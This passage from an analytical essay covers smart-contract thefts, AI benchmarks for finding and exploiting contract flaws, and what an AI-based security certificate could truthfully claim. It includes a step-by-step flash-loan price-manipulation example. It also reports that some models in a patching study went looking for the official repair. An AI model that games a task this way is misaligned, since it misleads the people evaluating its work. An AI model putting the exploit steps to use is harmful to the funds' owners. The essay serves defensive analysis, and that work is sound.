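The October 2021 audit is the most worrying because its engineers found the problem. Trail of Bits says attackers used the same vulnerability it had reported, but in 2021 its engineers couldn't tell whether it was exploitable in the pools they were reviewing. They recommended extensive fuzzing of the rounding. Most large thefts in those years had other causes, so few people saw a rounding loss of one unit as dangerous. A stricter reader of the report would have taken "undetermined" as a reason not to rely on the code until someone had established whether the flaw was exploitable.

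### Cetus and the check with the wrong limit

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025. The theft took under 15 minutes, according to Merkle Science's *Hack Track* (2025).

The fault was in a check meant to prevent overflow, which happens when a number gets too big for the space that stores it. The flaw in Lean's runtime was also an overflow. A calculator that keeps only the last eight digits would show 1,000,003 × 100 as 300 instead of 100,000,300. A safe check would refuse to multiply any number of 1,000,000 or more by 100. Cetus's check was like one that refuses only numbers above 99,000,000, and so lets 1,000,003 through.

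The actual numbers had up to 256 binary digits, and the program multiplied them by 2⁶⁴. It should have rejected any number of 2¹⁹² or more, but it rejected only those above 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², which is close to the largest number that fits. The fix, which ChainCatcher reproduces, changes little besides this limit.

Cetus used this calculation to set the price of a share of a pool. The attacker asked for an enormous share, the multiplication overflowed, and the price came out tiny. The attacker paid it and then exchanged the share for other people's money.

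The faulty check was in an open-source mathematics library. Merkle Science calls it a third-party library, but ChainCatcher links to a fix in a repository under Cetus's own name, so Cetus could hardly disclaim responsibility for it. An earlier audit had flagged an arithmetic check. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, Cetus had to explain that this was a different problem from the one the attacker used. Someone who read the audit and saw that Cetus had dealt with that finding could easily have concluded that the arithmetic was now safe.

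Trying to prove the function correct would probably have exposed this fault. The requirement is simple to state, since the function must either return the exact product or report an overflow. The proof would have failed for numbers just above 2¹⁹².

### Correct code that relies on the wrong price

Some thefts don't require this kind of mistake. Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 dollars, and must keep the product of the two amounts constant at 2,000,000,000. It sets the price of ether by dividing its dollars by its ether, which gives $2,000 per ether, the same price as everywhere else.

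A separate contract makes loans. It accepts ether as collateral, looks up the pool's price, and lends up to 75% of what the ether is worth at that price. An attacker can now do the following:

1. Borrow 2,000,000 dollars with a flash loan and pay it into the pool, which then holds 4,000,000 dollars.
2. Take out 500 ether. The pool keeps the other 500, because 500 × 4,000,000 is still 2,000,000,000. It now quotes 4,000,000 / 500 = $8,000 per ether.
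3. Hand the 500 ether to the lending contract, which values it at 500 × $8,000 = $4,000,000 and lends 75% of that, or 3,000,000 dollars.
4. Repay the flash loan and never repay the other one.

The attacker gains 1,000,000 dollars before fees. The lender loses 2,000,000 dollars, because it paid out 3,000,000 and holds 500 ether worth only 1,000,000 at the price elsewhere. The other million goes to whoever next sells ether to the pool at its inflated price, which could be the attacker again.

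Both contracts did what their programmers intended. Someone could prove that the pool keeps its product constant and that the lender never lends more than 75% of the quoted value. The mistake was assuming that the quoted price is what the ether is worth. That assumption isn't in either contract's rules, and auditors who reviewed only the pool or only the lender might have no reason to question it.

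The lender could use a price averaged over half an hour instead. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, or 150 in half an hour. If the pool's price is $8,000 in one block and $2,000 in the other 149, the average is $2,040. The lender would then lend only $765,000 against ether that cost the attacker $2,000,000. But an attacker who could hold the price up for long enough would still succeed, so the lender still relies on the assumption, though it is safer with the average.

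Many lenders get market prices from a service called a price feed, and they assume that its prices are correct. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* reports that on 3 December 2026 an attacker stole that amount from Hydration, a lending system, by forging a price update. According to DefiLlama, the forged update valued a token at $2 billion, and the attacker used one-hundredth of a token as collateral. A flaw in Hydration's code had let the attacker act as an administrator of the price feed. But Hegic, which sells options on ether, reported no vulnerability in its contracts after a trader made over $1 million in November from wrong prices supplied by its pricing service, which runs outside the blockchain.

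People may not agree that such a trade is an attack. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took $114 million from Mango Markets by pushing up the price of a token and borrowing against it. Fortune's *5 biggest crypto hacks 2022* (2022) quotes Eisenberg as calling this "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". Mango's customers disagreed, but Eisenberg's claim is defensible if the code is the only specification.

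### What verification has and hasn't prevented

Contracts look like ideal candidates for formal verification because they are short, their developers rarely change them, and a mistake can cost more than the proof. Specialised firms have been proving properties of contracts for years. One of them, Certora, reports that its proofs exposed a subtle rounding problem in Kamino Lending and a fault in how another project, infiniFi, paid customers back. Both teams fixed the problems. Nobody can say how much money this saved, because there is no record of thefts that never happened.

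Balancer v2 also had proofs. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, Certora had verified key properties of its solvency in 2022. Those properties were not enough to prevent a theft three years later. A stronger requirement would be that no sequence of trades lets a customer take out more value than they put in. Trail of Bits points out that developers can follow the usual rule of rounding in the contract's favour at each step and still miss losses that build up over several operations.

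After the theft, Certora checked that the newer Balancer v3 rounds correctly, and Trail of Bits independently confirmed that v3 did not have this vulnerability. This result is useful, but by then the investigators knew which property to check.

Proofs about a contract also depend on the cryptography it uses. In White's *Assume it's cooked*, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warn that people should now treat BN254, a widely used piece of cryptography, as insecure. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, relies on BN254 and held about $491 million at the time of the warning in December 2026. One of the researchers thought there was a "material chance" that someone could drain it with a single forged proof. Such an attack could work even if an auditor had correctly found no flaws in the contracts' code. Nobody can change those contracts, so the foundation told users to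 withdraw their money.

### How well AI detectors do on contracts

Researchers like to test AI models on contracts because success is easy to measure. An attack works if the model ends up with more money. In December 2025 Anthropic and the MATS research programme introduced SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each model had an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write an attack that raised the model's balance past a set minimum. The models ran their attacks on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real money moved. CryptoRank reports that ten models together broke 207 of the contracts (51%) and stole a simulated $550.1 million.

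To reduce the risk that the models had already seen the answers, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days* reports that the models broke 19 of them (56%) in simulated attacks worth $4.6 million.

All of those contracts had a flaw for the models to find. In a second experiment, closer to a certifier's job, AI agents searched 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* gives GPT-5's simulated revenue as $3,694 and its cost as $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,847 contracts were safe. A test based on profit would also miss a flaw that lets someone freeze other people's money without gaining any.

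EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, measures detection separately from repair and attack. It began with 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, though OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives the number as 117. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes its three tasks. In the first, an agent reviews the code and writes a report, and another model judges how many of the known flaws the agent found. In the second, the agent repairs the code, which must still pass its original tests and block the known attacks. In the third, the agent attacks the contract on a private blockchain.

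Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, set the same three tasks using 541 real thefts. The best score on each task was:

| Test | Detection | Exploitation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The EVMbench scores come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. In both tests, the best agent at detection missed more than half of the known flaws, and the best agent at exploitation scored higher than the best agent at detection. The gap between them was 26 points on EVMbench but only about six on CyberChainBench. The EVMbench gap is probably inflated, because the exploitation and repair tasks used smaller sets of flaws.

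Part of the gap may come from how agents decide when to stop. An agent trying to steal money can check its balance and keep going until an attack works, but an agent writing a report has no such signal. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that agents sometimes stopped after finding a single issue. One flaw may be enough to rob a contract, so an audit that stops at the first one is a very poor basis for certifying it.

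Some of the answers EVMbench uses for grading are wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four flaws labelled as high severity that nobody could exploit. Removing these four from the 120 would barely change the scores, but they show that even professional auditors' lists contain false alarms. The tested models are also old by now, and current ones would probably score higher.

Even those older models made attacks cheap. The best agent in the test by Huang and colleagues made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* puts the median theft in the first half of 2026 at about $219,000, which would pay for more than 90,000 attempts. TRM counted 207 thefts in those six months, up from 83 a year earlier, and 125 of them exploited flaws in contracts. Cheap AI searches could explain some of that rise, though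 TRM attributes it mainly to the growing number of contracts to attack.

### Thefts that no scan of a contract can catch

Flaws in contracts cause most of the thefts but account for a minority of the money lost. TRM found that about 15% of thefts in the first half of 2026 went through stolen keys or other parts of the systems that control payments, and these accounted for 76% of the $972 million lost. Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026* reports that Blockaid, another security company, counted the thefts differently and got 74%, or $789 million.

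These shares depend heavily on two thefts in April, from Drift and KelpDAO, totaling about $577 million. Without them, the 76% in TRM's figures drops to about 41%, which is still a lot of money lost to a problem that contract audits mostly don't address.

Drift, a trading system on the Solana blockchain, was robbed in 2026. A small group called its Security Council held administrative powers over the contracts. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift as saying that an attacker had rapidly taken over those powers. The attack used a Solana feature that lets people sign a transaction now and submit it later. altFINS's *DeFi Hacks 2026* reports that North Korean hackers had spent six months winning people's trust in person. Once they had control, they added a fake asset, manipulated its price and borrowed real money against it, much as in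 the example of the lender and the pool.

The contracts accepted the fake asset because an administrator's orders were valid under the contracts' own rules. A detector could have searched every line of code without finding a mistake. A good auditor could still have asked how much an administrator was able to steal, and recommended a delay before any new asset counted as collateral. Trail of Bits recommends such delays, along with limits on how fast money can leave. DefiLlama records that in November 2026 an attacker withdrew $2.23 million from Arcus Perps, another trading system, through an accounting flaw, but a limit of this kind blocked requests for another $3 million.

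The largest theft on record, in October 2026, did not involve a contract flaw either. Binance, which runs the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.34 billion. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the attack to a fake job offer. During the second interview, a Binance engineer downloaded an assignment that contained malicious code. The attackers spread from that engineer's computer to two others and, by 29 October, had reached the tools that control the company's wallets. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

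*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) points out that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, and that nobody stole the company's keys. A blockchain can check that a signature is genuine, but not whether the owner wanted to make the payment. By early December, DefiLlama had recorded $8.855 billion in losses for the year, 72% of which came from the Binance theft.

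The pattern also holds in a more ordinary month. In November, the security company CertiK counted 34 exploits that cost $21.5 million and 11 wallet breaches that cost $207.6 million (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). The wallet total includes $133 million from an attack on a French bank, which arguably doesn't belong in the comparison, but the other ten breaches still cost more than three times as much as all the exploits.

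Some thefts of signing keys begin with a flaw in code that the contract's auditors had no reason to see. In November 2026 an attacker stole $10.39 million from a trading firm that used the exchange Lighter. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, but the firm had written its own software for signing requests, and it reused some of these numbers. Anyone could then calculate the firm's keys from signatures that Lighter had made public. An AI detector might well have found the mistake in a scan of the firm's software, but a scan of Lighter's contracts would not have included that code.

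## Why does the same gap call for different evidence in software, driving and blockchain?

Nobody can test every input to a browser, every scene on a road or every sequence of trades in a contract. Yet people accept very different evidence in the three fields. Waymo's crash rate is a good reason to ride in its cars, but ten years without a break-in is a poor reason to trust a program. The table compares the fields.

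| | Software such as a browser | Driverless cars | Smart contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the dangerous inputs? | Attackers | Mostly chance | Attackers |
| Can anyone write a full specification? | Only for some parts | No | Often for the code, rarely for its economic purpose |
| How much of the environment can a model cover? | Little, because of outside services and hardware | Physics well, people's behaviour poorly | The blockchain's rules well, prices and key-holders poorly |
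| Can people undo a failure? | They can restore a service but not recall leaked data | They can repair a car but not always an injury | Rarely, unless someone freezes the money in time |
| How fast does a fix reach users? | Days for a browser, never for some devices | Days or weeks | Quickly if developers kept a key, otherwise never |
| How far does one flaw spread? | To every copy | To every car with the same software | To every contract that reuses the code |
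| What evidence do people accept? | Scans, tests and a record of prompt repairs | Crash rates, scenario tests and a safety case | Audits, sometimes with proofs |

Smart contracts come closest to allowing a full specification, because they are short and a prover can also read the other contracts they interact with. But anyone can publish a new contract later, and a proof about existing contracts can't establish what ether will be worth when the new one starts trading.

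Extra copies of a system protect it against some attacks but do little against others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address system. An attacker has to guess 13 passwords if each server has its own, but if all 13 run software with the same back door, an attacker who breaks into one can enter the other 12 with hardly any extra effort.

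### Rare faults and rare flaws

Suppose a driverless car has a fault that causes a crash once in 100 million miles, and the fleet drives four million miles a week. The fault will cause about two crashes a year. If engineers discover the fault and take six months to repair it, the crash rate will stay about the same during those months, because cars meet the conditions that trigger it by chance. A regulator can compare those two crashes with the number that human drivers would have had.

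Suppose a web service receives four million requests a week and mishandles one in 100 million. Its customers will trigger the flaw about twice a year and will probably consider the service very reliable. But an attacker who works out which request triggers the flaw can send that request a thousand times in an afternoon.

Safety engineers can therefore set probability targets that would make little sense for security, where an attacker would aim for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how aviation certification grades failures from minor to catastrophic and gives each grade a target probability, with the lowest for catastrophic failures.

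Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, makes a similar objection to an article in The Economist. The article recommended that people who build software on AI models learn from Victorian engineers, who allowed for unreliable iron by making their structures stronger than necessary. Willison replies that in application security "99% is a failing grade". An attacker can search for a system's weakest point and keep trying, whereas the load on a bridge isn't aimed at its weakest girder. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

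Not everyone accepts average rates, even for cars. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes an objection that a drug company can't escape the rules on trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. The post describes the arguments on both sides as compelling. The dispute is about which rate to accept and who should bear the risk, but both sides can at least measure the rate.

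Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability has a place in security because a system's owner can't predict when the next attack will succeed, even when the attack is deliberate. They distinguish the first intrusion through a flaw from later ones, because attackers may exploit a newly discovered flaw intensively until someone fixes it.

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of discovering a certain flaw, and can then use it to break into 50 computers a day. If a repair reaches everyone ten days after the attacks begin, attackers will break into an expected 0.1 × 50 × 10 = 50 computers a year. If the repair takes 100 days, the expected number is 500. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the chance of discovery, and nobody can learn either number by counting failures in ordinary use.

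Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that AI detectors favour defenders, as long as they can get patches to users quickly. But Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that large organisations delay updates to test them, and that some internet-connected devices can't be patched at all.

### Cars have attackers too

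Driverless cars are computers with radio links, so an attacker might find a way to send commands to a whole fleet. The fleet's crash record would not have revealed this risk. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites separate standards for functional safety (ISO 26262) and cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434).

Some attacks on cars add little to the ordinary dangers of driving. Researchers have shown that stickers on a stop sign can make image-recognition software misread it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that attackers may have little financial motive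 to harm self-driving cars. That is plausible for thieves but much less so for a hostile government or someone who demands a ransom to release a fleet.

A stronger claim is that a sufficiently safe system is already secure against most attacks. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (2016), a discussion among safety engineers, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell argues that where the acceptable failure probability is one in ten million or lower, natural failures can produce anything an attacker could, except a coordinated attack on independent components. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist, replies that natural failures would have to be very persistent and energetic to do this.

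Johnson's doubt seems right for software. The earlier function that fails on one 64-bit value would easily meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, even if it received a million random inputs an hour. But an attacker who reads the code can make it fail at will.

Driscoll's exception for coordinated attacks also matters. Suppose a car's camera and radar each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. Langner (2017) notes that safety analyses of industrial plants used to leave out such combinations as too unlikely, although an attacker would logically cause them on purpose.

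### Attackers have limits too

Before AI detectors, Mozilla's goal was to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and that even those organisations would hesitate to waste one on an unimportant target. Mozilla didn't expect to eliminate every possible attack. Its goal was sensible, and a program can meet it while still having flaws.

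Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, an essay from 2001, explains why defenders found even this difficult. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of them, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug isn't among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which would require 100 million hours, but the argument works either way.)

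AI could reverse this result by making searches cheaper, even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose each side can now do 1,000 times as much testing, so the defender still has 10,000 times the attacker's hours. After ten billion hours, the chance that the defender has missed any given bug is e⁻¹⁰, so about 45 of the million are left. If the defender has repaired the rest, the attacker has less than a 5% chance of finding one of the 45 in a million hours. This supports Mozilla's argument that attackers lose their advantage when discoveries become cheap for everyone.

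The calculation is optimistic, though, because it gives every bug the same chance of discovery and so leaves out flaws the defender's detector can never find. Somebody would also have to repair nearly a million bugs, and Anderson joked that the vendor would stop reading the defender's reports long before they were all fixed.

Layers of defence, such as Firefox's sandbox, can help with the flaws that remain, because an attacker then needs more than one. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two have the same weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two systems that try to detect attacks:

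P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the shares of attacks that each system misses. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one system to detect tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half of all attacks are simple and half are sophisticated, and each of two systems misses 1% of the simple ones and 19% of the sophisticated ones, or 10% overall. Then 1.8% of attacks get past both systems, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying 10% by 10%. Attackers who use only sophisticated methods get 3.6% through. If the second system instead missed 19% of the simple attacks and 1% of the sophisticated ones, only 0.19% would get past both, and attackers would gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other. A defender should therefore choose a second layer that is strong where the first is weak, even if another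 product has a better average score.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, compared cars with software in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014, but a usable service was still years away. Karpathy attributed the delay to a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Tesla gained perhaps two or three nines in Karpathy's five years there.

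Karpathy thinks production software needs the same care as driving, because one mistake could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car crash can kill, but the possible harm from software is "almost unbounded". Patel added that because a coding agent works so fast, a mistake a person would make once in seven years could come much sooner.

Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have to some extent, and that copying a program costs far less than building another car. Karpathy doubted how much of this the models already provide, but agreed that software is vastly easier to change than anything physical. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Waymo already works well and can add more nines of reliability later. Waymo's growth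 since then supports his view, at least on driving.

None of them discusses how much a nine helps when someone is attacking the system. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 crashes a year and a program has 1,000 flaws, and each nine removes 90% of them. As in the earlier example, 500 attackers search the program independently, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw.

| Nines gained | Crashes a year | Flaws left | Chance that an attacker finds at least one flaw |
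|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 39% |

The first two nines prevent 990 crashes a year but barely change the chance that someone can break into the program. They still help security a little, since attackers will find fewer ways in and may need longer to find the first. Steady progress on flaws brings equally steady reductions in crashes, but gains in security will probably lag behind for a long time.

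### What the fields can borrow from each other

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that established reliability methods still apply to AI, but that engineers have to rethink what stress, repair and exposure mean. Exposure can be the number of miles driven for a car, but a better measure for a program under attack is how much effort capable people have spent trying to break in.

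Comparison with an average is also less useful in software security than in driving. A car that crashes less often than human drivers makes the roads safer. A program with half as many flaws as its competitors may persuade a casual thief to go elsewhere, but it won't deter someone who wants the records of one particular hospital.

Waymo restricts where its cars drive until a repair is ready, and a software company can similarly switch off a vulnerable feature while it waits for a patch. Car makers can also search for failures the way an attacker would. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion. If a powerful adversary tries hard to make the system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either.

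Some contract developers limit how fast money can leave a contract, which is a useful answer to Karpathy's worry about unbounded harm. A hospital could limit each account to opening 50 patient records an hour. If the hospital notices a break-in within a day, an intruder with one stolen account gets at most 1,200 records instead of a million, whichever flaw let them in. But the limit has to be in a part of the system that the intruder can't change, so that part needs much stronger evidence of security than the rest.

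## What could a security certificate based on AI analysis truthfully say?

Security certificates are older than AI detectors, and the careful ones don't state that a product has no flaws. Governments have long bought products certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard that rates a product by the strength of attacker it can resist. Evaluators look for vulnerabilities, try to exploit them and score how hard each attack was. They add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it and special equipment that the attack required.

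Suppose an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4 points) to break into a product, using only public information, ordinary equipment and unrestricted access (0 points each). The attack scores 10. Evaluators treat a score of 9 or less as within reach of an attacker with "basic" potential, so a product with this flaw can still pass at the two lowest of the five levels. If an AI model lets a beginner do the same in an afternoon, the score drops to zero and the unchanged product fails at every level.

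### Known flaws and findable flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Under its *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, these products must "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement holds "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. According to Mayoral-Vilches's *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a flaw is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions.

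This rule takes effect on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The European Commission published guidance on the law in July 2026, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that it isn't binding and changes no obligation or date.

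How much the rule requires depends largely on what counts as a "known" flaw. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026) reports that under a March draft of the guidance, an exploitable flaw counts as known once it appears in a prominent public database, such as the CVE List of published vulnerabilities. A flaw that nobody has found doesn't break the rule, so the rule, read on its own, would give a company a reason not to look for flaws.

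Other duties make that a poor strategy. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that manufacturers must test their products regularly for as long as they support them, and must update the tests when new threats appear. A company that finds an exploitable flaw just before release may weigh the danger against the case for briefly delaying the fix. But Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) says that cost and commercial strategy alone don't justify leaving a known flaw in place.

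Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that companies no longer have a reason to claim they didn't know about a vulnerability, because AI tools can show it (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*). That is fair for flaws that a cheap scan reliably finds, but too harsh on a company that searched with the best model available and missed something.

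Mayoral-Vilches distinguishes known flaws from findable ones. A week after an assessment, an AI agent may be able to find a flaw that nobody knew about on the day, at around $100 per attempt. The paper proposes judging products against a stated level of attacker capability, which regulators would update periodically. It also recommends defensive AI agents of the kind that Mayoral-Vilches's employer, Alias Robotics, develops, but the proposal is useful without them. An assessor can check whether a named model finds any flaws in a product on a $5,000 budget, but can't check that the product has no findable flaws in general.

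### How long a verdict lasts

A verdict applies only to the code the detector searched, and people may not use that code for long. Mozilla, for example, released Firefox 158 on 13 October 2026 and Firefox 159 on 27 October. A program can also change without a new version number if its installer downloads the latest copy of a library each time. Two hospitals that install "version 4.2" a month apart may then run different code, and a certificate could be true for only one of them.

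The date a product legally enters the market doesn't change with every update. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), gives the example of a company that releases a program on 1 January 2028 and a minor update on 15 January. Someone who buys the updated program on 30 January gets a product that legally entered the market on 1 January. Only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This spares companies from repeating the paperwork for every small repair, but a small repair can still introduce a serious flaw.

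A stronger model can invalidate a security verdict even if the code stays the same. Mayoral-Vilches points out that a new attack tool isn't a modification of any product, so its release doesn't trigger a reassessment under the Act. Certifiers also can't easily predict when attackers will get such a tool. In July 2026 ENISA expected that openly downloadable models might match the leading ones within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). Less than three months later, Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic test of 100 exploitation tasks in which the downloadable GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview and none for Claude Opus 4.6. This is only one test, but a certificate that relied on the forecast could have stayed in force for most of a year after its assumptions stopped being true.

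Attackers may exploit a flaw as soon as someone publishes it. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data leave out flaws that never had an exploit, so the typical flaw is less urgent than this. Still, a certificate should lapse as soon as someone confirms a serious flaw within its scope, without waiting for an annual review.

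### When the repair is wrong

Certifiers will want the flaws found by a scan repaired before they sign, so they need to know how often repairs work. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives detailed results from the patching experiment by Mierczuk and colleagues, who work there. They chose six recent vulnerabilities whose proper repair involved several files, functions or routes through the code. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model had gone looking for the official repair. The rest turned out as follows:

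- 26.0% removed the vulnerability without materially changing what the program did.
- 20.1% removed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the security firm Trail of Bits objected that some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong repair or not to test the work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. In Trail of Bits' own review, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack the researchers had supplied, but Wheeler adds that the firm considers 86% far too generous as a measure of full repairs.

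The two percentages measure different things. The `lookup` function from earlier, for example, reads outside its table whenever i is negative. Suppose the supplied attack uses −1. A patch that rejects only −1 blocks that attack and counts towards the 86%, but an attacker can send −2 instead. A patch that rejects everything below 1 fixes the flaw but also blocks position 0, a valid entry, so it counts towards the 20.1%. To count towards the 26.0%, a patch has to reject every negative number and still let the function return all ten entries.

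The real patches had similar faults. One of the six vulnerabilities, in a toolkit called Spring AI, let attackers run their own code by sending text to an unsafe component. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the text, but the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a category for patches that pass every automatic check without correctly fixing the flaw, and a certifier who only reruns the original attack would accept them.

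The objection about misleading prompts is valid but explains only part of the low score. With carefully checked guidance, the models produced clean repairs 31% of the time, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. A bigger problem is that AI models graded the repairs. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile but detailed critique, reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux flaw, 248 patches repeated a mistake from the maintainers' first repair, and the graders caught 24 of them. Missing the other 224 made the repair models look better than they were. The maintainers' mistake also shows that expert human repairs can fail.

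Both sides had a stake in the argument. The paper criticises patches from an OpenAI repair programme, and Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in that programme. Hussain also harshly criticises the paper's rigour. Another benchmark, PatchBench, may be a better guide. According to Wheeler, the best agent tested correctly repaired 59% of a varied set of flaws, and 31% could not be repaired by any agent.

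Good engineers who review every patch should do better than this, but even small failure rates add up over many repairs. If a scan finds 20 flaws and each repair has a 90% chance of being complete, the chance that all 20 are complete is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A certificate therefore has to describe how the repairs were checked, and the final scan has to cover the repaired version.

### A sample certificate

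Here is what a certificate for an imaginary hospital records program might look like.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | RecordServer 4.2.1, identified by a digital fingerprint of the exact files |
| Code covered | All 640 source files of the server and the 12 libraries shipped with it |
| Not covered | The operating system, the processor, the outside login service and each hospital's own settings |
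| Attackers considered | Anyone on the internet, and patients with ordinary accounts. Not administrators or anyone with physical access to the server |
| Rules checked | No memory errors, and the 14 access rules that the hospital approved on 2 November 2026 |
| Repairs | Earlier scans found 20 flaws. Engineers repaired them all, and a separate team looked for other routes to each one |
| Final search | 100 independent runs of one named model and harness, at a total cost of $20,000, ending on 27 November 2026. No flaw found |
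| Planted flaws found | 46 of 50 memory errors and 11 of 20 access mistakes |
| Proved | The image decoder never reads or writes outside its own memory on files under 64 MB, if the processor and operating system behave as documented |
| Estimated residual risk | One more run of the same search has less than a 3% chance of finding a flaw (95% confidence) |
| Expiry | On any change to the covered code, on any confirmed breach of a listed rule, when a public model beats the named one by a set margin on a set test, or on 27 February 2027 |

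A version number can cover more than one build, so the certificate identifies the program by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files. Changing even one character of the program almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so a hospital can check that it has the program the certifier examined.

The exclusions are near the top because customers rely on them as much as on the results. Balancer's customers had five accurate audit reports, but none covered the combination of code that attackers later exploited. The theft from Drift showed that leaving out administrators is also a serious limitation. A hospital worried about dishonest staff would need a different certificate.

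The access rules need the hospital's approval because the code doesn't contain them. If the hospital forgot to list its rule about nurse practitioners, the certificate would still be true even though the nurse practitioners would still have access.

The certifier names the model and the budget so that readers can compare the search with what attackers can afford. Chu, in *More Vulnerabilities, Not More Security*, similarly asks providers to disclose what they searched, confirmed and filtered out, and what their tools missed in controlled tests. Chu's company sells security software, but buyers would be right to ask for all of this.

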